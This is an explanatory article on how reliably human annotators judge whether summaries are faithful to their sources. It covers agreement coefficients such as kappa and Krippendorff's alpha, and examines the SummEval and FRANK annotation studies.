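# Annotator Agreement and Expertise in Judging Whether Summaries Are Faithful

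## Faithfulness labels and the measures of agreement

A summary is faithful to its source, or factually consistent with it, when the source supports every statement in the summary. Faithfulness matters most for programs that write summaries in their own words instead of copying sentences from the source, because these programs sometimes produce fluent sentences that the source does not support. To measure how often this happens, researchers pay people to compare summaries with their sources and label what they find. They then use the same labels to test programs that check summaries automatically. If the labels are wrong, both the measured error rate and the test results will be wrong, and most summaries have no reference answers other than the labels.

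Suppose a local newspaper prints three sentences:

> The town council voted on Monday to close the Mill Street swimming pool. Repairs would have cost £2 million. The pool will shut at the end of March.

A program summarises them like this:

> The council has voted to close the Mill Street pool, which will shut at the end of May. Residents protested outside the town hall.

The closing date contradicts the article, and the protest is unsupported though not contradicted. Both count as factual errors. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people judge long summaries, defines a factual error as a statement that contradicts the source, or that the source does not directly state, heavily imply or logically entail. The word "heavily" leaves room for judgement. If the summary had said that the council found the repairs too expensive, one careful reader would accept this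 as implied, and another would object that the article never gives cost as the reason. Some disagreement between annotators comes from unclear cases like this, not from carelessness.

Faithfulness is judged only against the source, so the last sentence of the summary is unfaithful even if residents really did protest outside the town hall. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied 500 BBC articles, each with five one-sentence summaries, four by programs and one by the journalist who wrote the article. They asked trained annotators to mark every stretch of text that the article did not support, and counted a summary as unfaithful when all three of its annotators had marked at least one word in common. By that test, 76.9% of the journalists' sentences were unfaithful, about the same share as for the programs (73.1% to 79.3%).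 The journalists had presumably not made anything up. Their sentences introduced the articles and often included true details that the rest of the article left out. But when annotators could also consult Wikipedia and a search engine, they found that over 90% of what the programs had added from outside the article was wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether a true addition counts as an error. Maynez and colleagues would tolerate one if it makes for a better summary. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, take the article as the ground truth and count as an error anything that a reader could not deduce from it. Strict faithfulness follows the latter rule. Terms also vary. Maynez and colleagues distinguish intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source, from extrinsic ones, which bring in material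 from elsewhere. This distinction is close to the one between contradiction and unsupported addition, but not quite the same. For example, one program called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", combining a name and an office that both appear in the article. This is classed as intrinsic under the annotation scheme simply because the article does not confirm it.

### Who judges, and the questions they answer

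Annotators, the people who supply the labels, differ a good deal in training. Crowdworkers take small paid tasks on open platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Researchers hire freelancers individually, for example through Upwork, and often give them a screening test first. The word "expert" has no settled meaning in this literature. It can mean a professional in the subject of the documents or one of the paper's own authors, so a claim about "expert labels" means little unless the reader knows who the experts were. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on summarising long documents and found annotators ranging from Mechanical Turk workers to expert graduates.

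Studies differ in the questions they ask as much as in the annotators they use. Some have annotators rate a whole summary on a scale, typically from 1 to 5. Pagnoni and colleagues asked for a yes or no judgment on each sentence and then the type of error, while Maynez and colleagues asked annotators to mark the unfaithful words. Annotators can also rank summaries. Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, showed workers four summaries of the same article and had them pick the most and the least consistent one.

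These formats can produce quite different labels for the same summary. In the swimming-pool example, annotators answering a yes/no question about each sentence would mark both sentences unfaithful, although half of the first is correct. On a five-point scale, one annotator might give the summary a 3 because the main news is right, and another might give it a 1 because a reader would turn up at a closed pool in April. In a ranking, the summary could come first if the other three are worse, and the label would not show that it has any errors.

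Researchers use faithfulness labels to compare summarisers and, at least as importantly now, to test automatic measures of summary quality. A set of human-labelled summaries used for such tests is called a meta-evaluation dataset. The long-standing measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Maynez and colleagues found that the single-word version of ROUGE had a correlation of only 0.197 with their annotators' judgments of faithfulness, compared with 0.431 for a program trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Training that program on the labels as well improved it slightly. When researchers test an automatic measure, the human label is the reference label, which counts as correct when the program and the person differ.

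Relying on faithfulness labels assumes that another group of annotators, given the same summaries and instructions, would have produced much the same labels. The usual check is to have several people label the same items independently and measure how often they agree. In the survey by Krishna and colleagues, 44 papers had people judge long summaries; 33 of these used more than one annotator for each summary, and only 12 reported any figure for agreement.

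### Correcting agreement for chance

The obvious measure of agreement is the percentage of items to which two annotators give the same label. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) explains its well-known weakness, which is that some agreement occurs by chance, and the amount depends on how many labels there are and how often annotators use each. Two annotators who choose between two labels by tossing a coin will agree about half the time, and two who label nearly every summary "faithful" will agree on nearly all of them, even if neither has read the source.

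Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the largest possible agreement beyond chance, and the numerator is the agreement beyond chance that the annotators achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance would produce. To estimate chance agreement, one multiplies the two annotators' rates of using each label and adds up the products for all the labels.

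Take 100 summaries and two annotators, A and B, who either flag a summary as unfaithful or pass it.

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **A passes** | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 2 + 92 = 94 summaries, so observed agreement is 94%. Each of them flags 5% of the summaries. If they had drawn those 5% by lot, both would have flagged the same summary 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and both would have passed it 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 90.5%, and

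kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095 ≈ 0.37.

Annotators who agree on 94 summaries out of 100 have achieved little more than a third of the agreement available beyond chance.

### Why rare errors lower kappa

Kappa is low because flags are rare. Suppose A and B still disagreed about six summaries, but agreed on flagging 47 and passing 47. Observed agreement would still be 94%, but chance agreement would drop to 50% and kappa would be 0.88. Agreement can exceed chance by up to 50 percentage points in this balanced case, but by only 9.5 points when each annotator flags 5% of summaries. Each disagreement removes one point in either case, so six disagreements lower kappa from 1 by 0.12 in the balanced case and by 0.63 when flags are rare.

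Artstein and Poesio note that when one label is rare, kappa is approximately the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. A flagged five summaries and B flagged two of those five, so the share is 0.40, close to the exact kappa of 0.37. The 92 summaries that both passed have little effect on kappa. When faithful summaries are the rare ones, as they were among the BBC sentences, kappa depends mainly on whether annotators agree on which few are faithful.

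When one label is much more common than the other, kappa can be low even if raters agree on most cases. Medicine has many examples, because most people doctors examine don't have the disease in question. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) compares two tables that both have 85% raw agreement. Kappa is 0.70 when the two labels are used about equally and 0.32 when one dominates. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) uses real data from two veterinary examiners who judged the left eyes of 60 dogs. They agreed on 53, nearly all of them healthy enough for breeding, so raw agreement was 88%, but kappa was only 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the numbers so that the 53 agreements split evenly between the two verdicts, kappa rose to 0.77.

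Statisticians disagree about whether this is a defect. Shankar and Bangdiwala treat it as a paradox and recommend a different measure, the B-statistic, which stays close to raw agreement when one label dominates. It is 0.82 for their lopsided table. Artstein and Poesio think the low kappa is justified, because reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and two annotators who pass everything without reading will also agree often. Their view seems more appropriate for faithfulness labels. One of Shankar and Bangdiwala's cases, translated into summaries, shows why. Two annotators each flag five summaries out of 100, but never the same one. Raw agreement is 90%, the B-statistic is about 0.90, and kappa is −0.05. Researchers collect these labels to find errors, so a measure near 0.90 is of little help to them when the annotators have found none of the same errors.

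Annotations of very lopsided data can be mostly correct even when kappa is low, as Artstein and Poesio point out, and in the worked example most of the "faithful" labels may well be right. Reporting agreement separately for each label, as Kowalska and colleagues advise, is easy and gives readers more information than kappa alone. Agreement on a label is twice the number of items to which both annotators gave it, divided by the total number of times the two annotators used it. For A and B this gives 4/10, or 40%, on flags and 184/190, or 97%, on passes. For the dogs' eyes it was 94% on the healthy verdict and 22% on the other.

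Rare errors also make kappa unstable. A and B each flagged five summaries, and their kappa was 0.37 because two of those were the same. With three in common, kappa would have been 0.58, and with only one, 0.16. Kowalska and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.38 for their kappa of 0.18, and their sample of 60 items is not unusually small for an agreement check. They also warn against comparing kappa between studies in which the labels occur at different rates. These rates routinely differ in research on summaries, because some programs make more errors than others and some kinds of article lead to more errors. Kappa may therefore be lower for a better summariser only because its output contains fewer errors to flag.

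### More than two annotators, and ratings on a scale

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators, but most studies of faithfulness use three or more. Fleiss' kappa handles these cases by measuring agreement between pairs of annotators. If two of three annotators flag a summary and the third passes it, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the observed agreement for that summary is one third. The formula uses the average over all summaries as the observed agreement. To calculate chance agreement, Fleiss' kappa pools the labels of all annotators into one overall rate for each label, whereas Cohen's kappa uses separate rates for each annotator. Artstein and Poesio show that this choice seldom changes the result much, and that the difference shrinks as the number of annotators grows. Rare labels lower Fleiss' kappa in the same way as Cohen's.

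Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead of agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For yes/no labels, Krippendorff's alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, and for the 100 summaries of A and B it is again 0.37. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, sets out a calculation that works for any number of annotators and does not require every annotator to have labelled every item. This suits crowdsourcing, where each worker labels only a fraction of the items. Tang and colleagues, who report alpha, had three workers label each batch of 20 summaries and limited each worker to two batches.

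Alpha can also weight disagreements by their size. On a five-point scale, the ordinary form of kappa counts a 4 against a 5 the same as a 1 against a 5. When ratings are treated as equally spaced, alpha uses the square of the difference, so the first disagreement counts 1 and the second 16. Krippendorff works through an example in which four observers rate 12 items and seven of the 48 ratings are missing. Alpha is 0.743 when the ratings are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 when they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 when they are treated as equally spaced numbers. It rises because most of the disagreements are small, and the weighted versions count small disagreements less. A reported alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the authors state which distance they used.

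Researchers disagree about how high a coefficient must be to count as good. Artstein and Poesio, after a decade of experience with these coefficients in their own field, thought that deciding on an adequate level was still "little more than a black art". Papers often describe their agreement with a word from a conventional scale. On the best-known scale, by the statisticians Landis and Koch, a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4 is "fair", up to 0.6 "moderate", up to 0.8 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Pagnoni and colleagues describe a kappa of 0.39 as moderate, though it falls just inside "fair" on that scale. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System* (2020), on how clinicians read traces of blood flow, uses two scales. On the second, McHugh's, the 0.37 from the worked example is "minimal" rather than "fair". Krippendorff was much stricter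 than Landis and Koch. Artstein and Poesio report that he at first allowed tentative conclusions from values above 0.67, and later called even a cut-off of 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

### Agreement is not accuracy

Now suppose that ten of the 100 summaries are unfaithful. Annotators A and B flag the same five of these and pass the other 95 summaries. Observed agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but the agreement figures alone can't show that both annotators missed half of the unfaithful summaries.

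Shankar and Bangdiwala define reliability as agreement between raters, and validity as agreement between a rater and a known correct answer. Artstein and Poesio regard reliability as a precondition for validity, since annotators who contradict each other cannot all be right, but they add that good agreement "cannot ensure validity". Two annotators may agree on the wrong label because both skim the long middle of an article or let a plausible detail pass.

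Measuring how accurate labels are requires correct answers from another source. *Recall* is the share of the truly unfaithful summaries that an annotator flags, here 5 out of 10, or 50%. *Precision* is the share of the flagged summaries that are truly unfaithful, here 5 out of 5, or 100%. The ordinary percentage of correct labels is 95%, but an annotator who passed all 100 summaries unread would reach 90%. For this reason researchers often prefer *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unfaithful summaries that the annotator flags and the share of faithful summaries that the annotator passes. For A and B it is (50% + 100%) / 2 = 75%. It is 50% for an annotator who passes everything or flags everything.

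Balanced accuracy can also be high despite many false alarms when errors are rare. A checker that flags all ten unfaithful summaries and ten of the 90 faithful ones has a balanced accuracy of 94%, although half of its flags are false alarms. Precision is the share of flagged summaries that are unfaithful, so it falls with false alarms, while recall falls when the checker misses unfaithful summaries.

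A small change to the example shows that agreement and accuracy are only loosely related. If A flags five of the ten unfaithful summaries and B flags the other five, each annotator is exactly as accurate as before, with a recall of 50% and a precision of 100%, but kappa falls from 1 to −0.05. Together they find all ten errors, whereas the pair in perfect agreement found five. Anyone who chose between these pairs by kappa would choose the one that leaves five errors in the data. However, flags raised by only one annotator are lost if the researchers keep only the errors that both annotators flagged, or that a majority flagged when there are several annotators.

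High agreement can also result from how researchers organise the work. Artstein and Poesio repeat Krippendorff's conditions for a sound test: the instructions are fixed in writing beforehand, the annotators are chosen by stated criteria, and they do not consult one another. If annotators discuss the difficult items before the researchers compute kappa, the figure no longer shows whether other people could reproduce the labels. Artstein and Poesio also worry that experts who have worked together for years may agree because they know what the research is for, and not because the instructions are clear. This concern applies to studies whose authors are the expert annotators, though it casts more doubt on whether their labels are reproducible than on whether they are correct.

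For labels that will train or test a program, the pattern of the mistakes can matter more than their number. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which programs learned well from very noisy labels if the noise was random, but did badly with highly consistent labels if the remaining disagreements followed a pattern. Agreement coefficients were poor predictors of how well the programs learned. Artstein and Poesio still consider agreement relevant, because one needs evidence that the labels capture something real. However, a blind spot that all annotators share is the kind of pattern a program can pick up.

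Suppose a checker is tested against the labels of the two annotators who agreed perfectly, who both caught five of the ten unfaithful summaries and missed the other five. A perfect checker flags all ten, so its recall is 100%, but its precision is only 50% because the five flags on summaries the annotators missed count as false alarms. A worse checker that misses the same five summaries as the annotators scores 100% on both measures.

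## SummEval: experts and crowdworkers score the same news summaries

Crowdworkers' judgments of summaries had a poor reputation well before faithfulness became a main concern. In 2009 the Text Analysis Conference (TAC), which runs shared tests for language-processing programs, gave entrants 44 topics, each with ten related news articles to condense into 100 words. Eight experts scored the results from 1 to 10 for overall quality and for linguistic quality. In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) had Mechanical Turk workers rescore the output of eight of these programs to test whether cheaper crowdworkers would rank the programs in the same order as the experts.

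Two workers scored each summary at seven cents per task, for a total of $55. They read the topic and two expert-written summaries before the program's summary, but they never saw the news articles, so they could judge only general quality and could not check faithfulness. Gillick and Liu admitted only workers with an approval rating of at least 96% on earlier tasks, but still rejected nearly 30% of the work because people had finished in under 25 seconds, usually entering the same score in every box. Raising the pay to ten cents made the problem worse.

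Two crowdworkers who scored the same summary differed by 2.4 points on average in overall quality. The experts have no matching figure because only one expert judged each summary. However, the competition entries happened to include 226 pairs of identical summaries, and an expert who scored both copies gave them the same overall score in only 119 cases. The two scores differed by about half a point on average, so a single expert's scores also contain some noise, though much less than the gap between two crowdworkers.

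The workers' ranking was most visibly wrong for a simple baseline program that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article until it reached 100 words. Both groups ranked it first for linguistic quality. The workers also ranked it first for overall quality, but the experts ranked it sixth out of eight, presumably because the start of one article leaves out most of what is in the other nine. Gillick and Liu concluded that amateurs either care more about readability than experts do or find it easier to recognise.

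They also estimated that differences between judges explained 44% of the variation in overall scores for the workers and 28% for the experts. This comparison probably overstates the gap. The paper's averages imply that well over a hundred workers took part, compared with eight experts, and a statistical model with that many judges would attribute about a third of the variation to them even if the scores were random. The misplaced baseline is better evidence that the workers' scores were less reliable.

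### The design of SummEval

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) compared experts and crowdworkers more directly by having both groups score the same summaries under the same instructions, with the source article in front of them. They picked 100 articles at random from the test portion of CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news stories with human-written bullet-point highlights, and obtained summaries of each from 16 programs published between 2017 and 2019. Five crowdworkers and three experts scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Coherence is how well the sentences build into an organised whole, fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, and relevance is the selection of important content. Consistency is the paper's term for faithfulness, and the researchers instructed annotators to take off points for invented facts.

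Annotators saw five summaries of an article at a time, in random order. One was always the human-written reference summary, which gave them a common point of comparison.

The crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk. They needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 97%, had to be in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, and earned about $12 an hour. An approval rate only measures how often past employers accepted a worker's output, on jobs that may not have required careful reading. Gillick and Liu had set almost the same threshold and still rejected nearly a third of what they received. *A Needle in a Haystack* (2022), on finding good Mechanical Turk workers to judge summaries, also argues that a simple qualification filter is not enough.

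The three experts had all written about summarisation, two in papers for academic conferences and one in an undergraduate thesis. They probably understood the difference between consistency and relevance better than most people do, and perhaps read more patiently, but they had no special knowledge of the events in the news.

### Agreement before and after the second round

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for the crowdworkers and 0.41 for the experts when each group first scored the summaries. Fabbri and colleagues considered both figures too low. At this point, choosing a group by agreement alone would have meant choosing the crowdworkers. After the experts completed a second round, their alpha rose to 0.71.

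Fabbri and colleagues also averaged each group's scores for each summary. The correlation between the two sets of averages was close to zero, even though the crowdworkers agreed moderately with one another. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that workers let their general impression of each summary influence all four scores, since the spread of the workers' scores looked much the same for every quality. That would explain how they could agree without measuring consistency. It does not fully explain the near-zero correlation, because one would expect the experts' scores to reflect a summary's general quality to some extent too.

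In the second round, an expert had to recheck a score that was more than two points away from another expert's, provided that the other two experts' scores were within a point of each other. If the scores were too scattered for this, all three experts rechecked theirs. For example, if a summary got 5, 5 and 2 for consistency, only the expert who gave the 2 would recheck it. With 5, 3 and 1, all three would recheck, and 5, 5 and 3 would stand. Experts could see one another's first-round scores as they rechecked. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged that this might pull scores towards the first-round average, and they encouraged the experts to remain critical and discuss contested cases.

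Some of the rise in alpha must come from experts correcting their mistakes. Three people who each assign 6,400 scores will misread some sentences and confuse some of the scales, and a colleague's very different score is a good reason to look again. But the rule is less suited to catching errors that experts overlook. An expert can give a 5 for consistency simply by failing to notice an error, whereas a 2 usually means that the expert found something wrong. A lone 2 among 5s may well come from the only expert who read closely enough, yet the rule requires that expert to reconsider. The other two return to the article only if someone starts a discussion.

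Alpha is the same whether experts reach full agreement by raising the low scores or lowering the high ones. For example, three experts might score 100 summaries, all giving 5 to 94 of them and 2 to another two. On the remaining four, two experts give a 5 and the third gives a 2. Alpha, with differences squared, is 0.59. It rises to 1 if the third expert changes those four scores to 5, which leaves two unfaithful summaries in the data, or if the other two experts change theirs to 2, which leaves six.

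The experts did not converge completely. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, analysed the expert scores from SummEval, presumably the revised ones, and found that all three experts gave the same score on only 12% of summaries for coherence and 14% for relevance. The second round addressed only large gaps, but closing these would have produced most of the gain in alpha, because alpha squares the differences. SummEval did not have a fourth expert score the same summaries without seeing the others' scores, which could have shown whether the revised scores were more accurate or only more alike. Of the two expert figures, only the 0.41 comes from people working independently, so it is the better guide to how well another three experts would reproduce the scores.

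### Three summaries of a palace guard's fall

Fabbri and colleagues print several summaries with the experts' and crowdworkers' average scores. Three of them are about the same story, in which a guard outside Buckingham Palace slipped on a manhole cover and a tourist, David Meadwell, filmed it.

| Summary | Consistency, experts | Consistency, crowdworkers | Fluency, experts | Fluency, crowdworkers |
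|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Readable, with factual errors | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Accurate but repetitive | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The second summary begins with Meadwell, the tourist, recording the scene and then says "he lost his footing", which makes it sound as if Meadwell fell. It later says the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". A reader who guesses that "he" means the guard might call the first problem bad writing rather than a factual error, but the second is clearly wrong. The experts gave the summary 2.0 for consistency and 4.7 for fluency, which fits a text that reads smoothly but contains errors. The crowdworkers gave it 3.4 for both.

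The third summary mentions twice in one sentence that the guard drops his rifle, and it describes the incident as "caught on camera camera camera". These are faults of style, and the experts took off points for fluency but not for consistency. The crowdworkers gave it 3.2 for consistency, lower than they gave the summary with the manhole cover. A researcher relying on their scores would have wrongly concluded that the manhole cover summary was more faithful to the article.

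These averages may hide some good work. An average of 3.4 from five workers could come from three 5s and two 1s, or from a mix of 3s and 4s. In the first case, two workers caught the error and three missed it, so a researcher could look for the careful workers. In the second, nobody felt strongly about the error, and the researcher would have to redesign the task, for example by having workers rank summaries instead of scoring them.

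In all five examples that Fabbri and colleagues print, the crowdworkers' average consistency scores lie between 3.2 and 3.8, while the experts' range from 1.7 to 5.0. The examples are useful mainly because anyone can check them, and the experts' final scores are plainly better here. This gives some support to the idea that the revised scores are accurate as well as similar. Fabbri and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate the contrast between the groups, so the examples do not show how common such cases are.

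### Agreement on consistency alone

The alphas that Fabbri and colleagues published cover all four qualities together, but later researchers have calculated alpha for consistency alone, which measures how reliable the faithfulness labels are. In *Rating Roulette*, a study of language models as judges, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) computed alpha separately for each quality, treating the scores as ranks. The experts reached 0.80 on consistency, 0.59 on fluency and 0.40 on relevance. Elangovan and colleagues, using the same type of alpha, got 0.55 for coherence. The crowdworkers were between 0.48 and 0.51 on every quality. Alpha between the two groups was never above 0.25.

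The experts therefore agreed most on consistency, and the overall figure of 0.71 understates that agreement. The overall figure is well above those for the other three qualities, probably because Fabbri and colleagues pooled all the scores into one calculation. Experts generally scored fluency higher than relevance, and a pooled calculation counts that shared pattern as agreement, even if the experts disagree about which summaries are relevant. Pooling would hardly affect the crowdworkers, who scored all four qualities alike, and their overall alpha of 0.49 falls within the narrow range of their separate figures. If this explanation is right, the experts' first-round agreement on some individual qualities must have been even lower than 0.41.

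The 0.80 for consistency also needs some caution, because most of the summaries had few errors to disagree about. Fabbri and colleagues list average expert scores for 17 sets of program output, including two versions of one program. Fourteen of them averaged above 4.6 out of 5 on consistency, and three programs account for nearly three quarters of all the points the experts took off. BART, one of the stronger programs, averaged 4.94. Over 100 summaries and three experts, that is a loss of about 18 points, the same as if all three experts had given two of the summaries a 2 and the rest a 5. T5, another strong program, averaged 4.93, and this difference is too small to conclude that BART was more faithful.

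With so few low scores, a handful of large disagreements can determine alpha, as four scores out of 300 did in the 100-summary example. The experts rechecked these large disagreements in the second round, so that round probably affected agreement on consistency more than the overall figures suggest. But Fabbri and colleagues report the first-round alpha only for the four qualities together, so readers can't tell how well the experts agreed on faithfulness before they saw one another's scores.

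Scores were high because most of the programs copied heavily from the article. The four that only selected whole sentences averaged between 4.97 and 4.99, and many of the others rephrased very little. The human-written reference summaries scored lower, at 4.47, because many included links and teasers for other stories that had no basis in the article. Maynez and colleagues had found a similar problem, on a far larger scale, in sentences written by BBC journalists.

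This copying affects what researchers can learn from testing an automatic measure on SummEval. Fabbri and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, to compare various measures' rankings of the programs with the experts' rankings. On consistency, a version of ROUGE that counts shared three-word sequences reached 0.71. The average length of the passages a program copied from the article reached 0.65, though it is hardly a measure of faithfulness. Fabbri and colleagues did not expect such strong correlations and attributed them partly to how little most programs rephrased. A measure can evidently do well on these labels by detecting copying, and it might do badly on programs that rephrase more.

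Researchers have nevertheless used SummEval widely to test automatic measures, usually with only the experts' scores. In *HaRiM+*, for example, Son, Park and colleagues (2022) tested their own measure against the expert scores alone, as they say other researchers had done. The experts' scores have thus become the reference, including in later benchmarks that convert them into yes/no labels. Given the palace-guard summaries, the experts seem the right choice of the two groups, but tests of many measures now depend on the same three people and any blind spots they shared.

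### The two-round method in later work

Other researchers adopted both the second round and the preference for experts. *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (Siledar, Nath and colleagues, 2024) used a second round to build SUMMEVAL-OP, a set of scored summaries of product reviews. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (Attri, Attri and colleagues, 2025) used one for M-OS-EVAL, where the summaries combine reviews with a product's description, specifications and ratings. Both papers cite Gillick and Liu and SummEval as reasons for not using crowdworkers. Their experts were students and young researchers with experience of summarising opinions. For M-OS-EVAL, three of them scored 14 language models' summaries for 50 products on seven qualities, including faithfulness.

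The two later projects used a stricter rule than SummEval, where an expert could recheck a score and leave it unchanged. In the later projects, the raters had to discuss every gap of two points or more until their scores were within one point of each other. This rule is almost certain to raise alpha whether or not the new scores are better, so the rise is weak evidence that the scores improved. Attri and colleagues nevertheless present the rise as confirming that their evaluation is robust.

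The figures for the separate qualities offer a rough way to tell correction from convergence. Raters can check faithfulness against the source, while specificity, meaning whether a summary gives details instead of generic opinions, depends more on taste. If raters mainly used the second round to go back to the source and correct oversights, that round should have removed a larger share of their disagreement about faithfulness than about specificity. The last column of the table gives the share removed, calculated from the distance between alpha and 1.

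| | Alpha, round one | Alpha, round two | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, four qualities together | 0.41 | 0.71 | 51% |
| SUMMEVAL-OP, faithfulness | 0.63 | 0.86 | 62% |
| SUMMEVAL-OP, specificity | 0.34 | 0.76 | 64% |
| M-OS-EVAL, faithfulness | 0.79 | 0.91 | 57% |
| M-OS-EVAL, specificity | 0.61 | 0.84 | 59% |

The second round removed about the same share of disagreement for both qualities. For the seven qualities in the two later datasets, the share is between 45% and 64%, with no sign that disagreement fell more for the checkable ones. This looks like the effect of a rule that brings scores together whatever the reason for the gap. Some of the changes may still be real corrections, because raters can also misunderstand a scale for specificity and correct this in discussion.

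The first-round figures are more informative. Before discussing anything, the raters for M-OS-EVAL reached 0.79 on faithfulness and an average of 0.70 over all seven qualities, compared with 0.41 for the experts in SummEval. Attri and colleagues attribute the high agreement on faithfulness to the product data, which raters could check a summary's claims against. Looking up a racquet's weight in a list of specifications is easier than deciding whether a news article implies something it never states.

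## FRANK: trained crowdworkers classify errors sentence by sentence

The crowdworkers in SummEval only gave each summary a number, so nobody can tell which errors they noticed. For the FRANK dataset, Pagnoni and colleagues trained Mechanical Turk workers to judge a summary one sentence at a time and classify any error they found. They argue that dividing factual errors into fairly well-defined types makes the basic yes/no judgment more objective. As evidence, they report that the workers' majority verdict agreed almost perfectly with an expert's.

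### Seven types of error

Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate the error types with a short text about vaccines. It reports that the FDA, the American drugs regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after an outbreak in 2014. To produce it, scientists had to sequence Ebola's DNA, then identify possible vaccines, and finally run successful clinical trials. The text adds that scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready "this year", although trials have started.

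| Type | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | "The Ebola vaccine was rejected by the FDA in 2019." |
| Entity | The person or thing involved | "The COVID-19 vaccine was approved by the FDA in 2019." |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | "The first vaccine for Ebola was approved by the FDA in 2014." |
| Coreference | A pronoun refers to the wrong thing, or to nothing | After a sentence about the Ebola vaccine: "They say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely to be ready this year." |
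| Discourse link | The order or logical connection of statements | Scientists must run successful trials and then sequence the virus's DNA. |
| Out of article | The article does not contain the information | "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine." |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to mean anything | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started." |

Predicate, entity and circumstance errors occur within a single statement, while coreference and link errors involve the connections between statements. Out-of-article and grammar errors cover sentences that a reader cannot check against the article. Workers could assign a sentence more than one error type or choose "other", which made up about 1% of errors.

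Coreference and grammar errors only loosely fit the usual idea of a factual error. In the coreference example, the article does support the claim about COVID-19, but the summary never mentions the scientists whom "they" refers to. A garbled sentence makes no clear claim that an article could contradict. In a pilot study for *FEQA*, Durmus, He and Diab (2020) found that workers often disagreed about whether incoherent sentences, such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 in the Premier League on Saturday", were faithful, so they removed meaningless sentences before asking about faithfulness. Pagnoni and colleagues instead count such sentences as errors. Either rule removes a source of disagreement, so it can raise agreement even if annotators get no better at spotting errors.

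### How the workers qualified

Pagnoni and colleagues took 250 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 250 from the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues also used. Five programs summarized each CNN/DailyMail article and four summarized each BBC article, producing 2,250 summaries with 4,942 sentences. The BBC summaries are one sentence long, and the CNN/DailyMail summaries average about three. Three workers judged each sentence in the context of the full summary and the article.

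New workers took a tutorial in which they annotated hand-written summaries containing every type of error and got feedback on their mistakes. They then had to score at least 85% on a qualification test. For each article in the paid work, they had to pick out which of three names did not appear in it. Pagnoni and colleagues also added altered sentences to the end of some summaries. To make these, they negated a statement, swapped a pronoun, scrambled the words or took a sentence from another article. They blocked workers who failed the question about names or got fewer than half of the altered sentences right.

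All workers earned 50% more than the average American minimum wage, with bonuses for scoring at least 60% on the continuing checks. Under 10% of workers were blocked when there were bonuses, compared with 30% without them.

This is much stricter than SummEval's approval-rate filter. But the continuing checks are better at catching inattention than poor judgment. Scrambled words and sentences from unrelated articles are obvious to anyone who reads them, and a worker could miss almost half of the planted errors without being blocked. The qualification test included every type of error, so it tested judgment better, but workers took it before they had any reason to hurry.

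### What "91% agree" means

By majority vote, 60% of the summaries contained at least one error (43% of those from CNN/DailyMail and 92% of those from the BBC). Fleiss' kappa for the yes/no judgment on sentences was 0.58. Pagnoni and colleagues also report that 91% of annotators agreed with the majority, though this figure makes agreement look stronger than it was.

When three people choose between two labels, at least two of them must agree. A sentence scores 100% if all three workers agree and 67% if one dissents, so the average cannot fall below 67%. The 91% average that Pagnoni and colleagues report implies that one worker dissented on about 27% of sentences, a figure they don't give, since 0.73 × 100% + 0.27 × 67% ≈ 91%.

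By a rough estimate, when one worker flagged a sentence, another had about a 70% chance of flagging it too. If 27% of sentences divided the workers, any two workers agreed 82% of the time on average. A kappa of 0.58 then implies chance agreement of about 57%, as expected if workers flagged about 31% of sentences. Three workers who flagged that many at random would still agree with their own majority 79% of the time.

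Pagnoni and colleagues compare their 91% with the 76.7% average from Durmus and colleagues. This comparison is unfair to the earlier study, which used five workers per sentence. With five workers, the minimum agreement is 60%, and workers who answered by coin toss would average 69%, compared with 75% for three workers. Durmus and colleagues also left out sentences that programs copied from the article, which are the easiest to judge.

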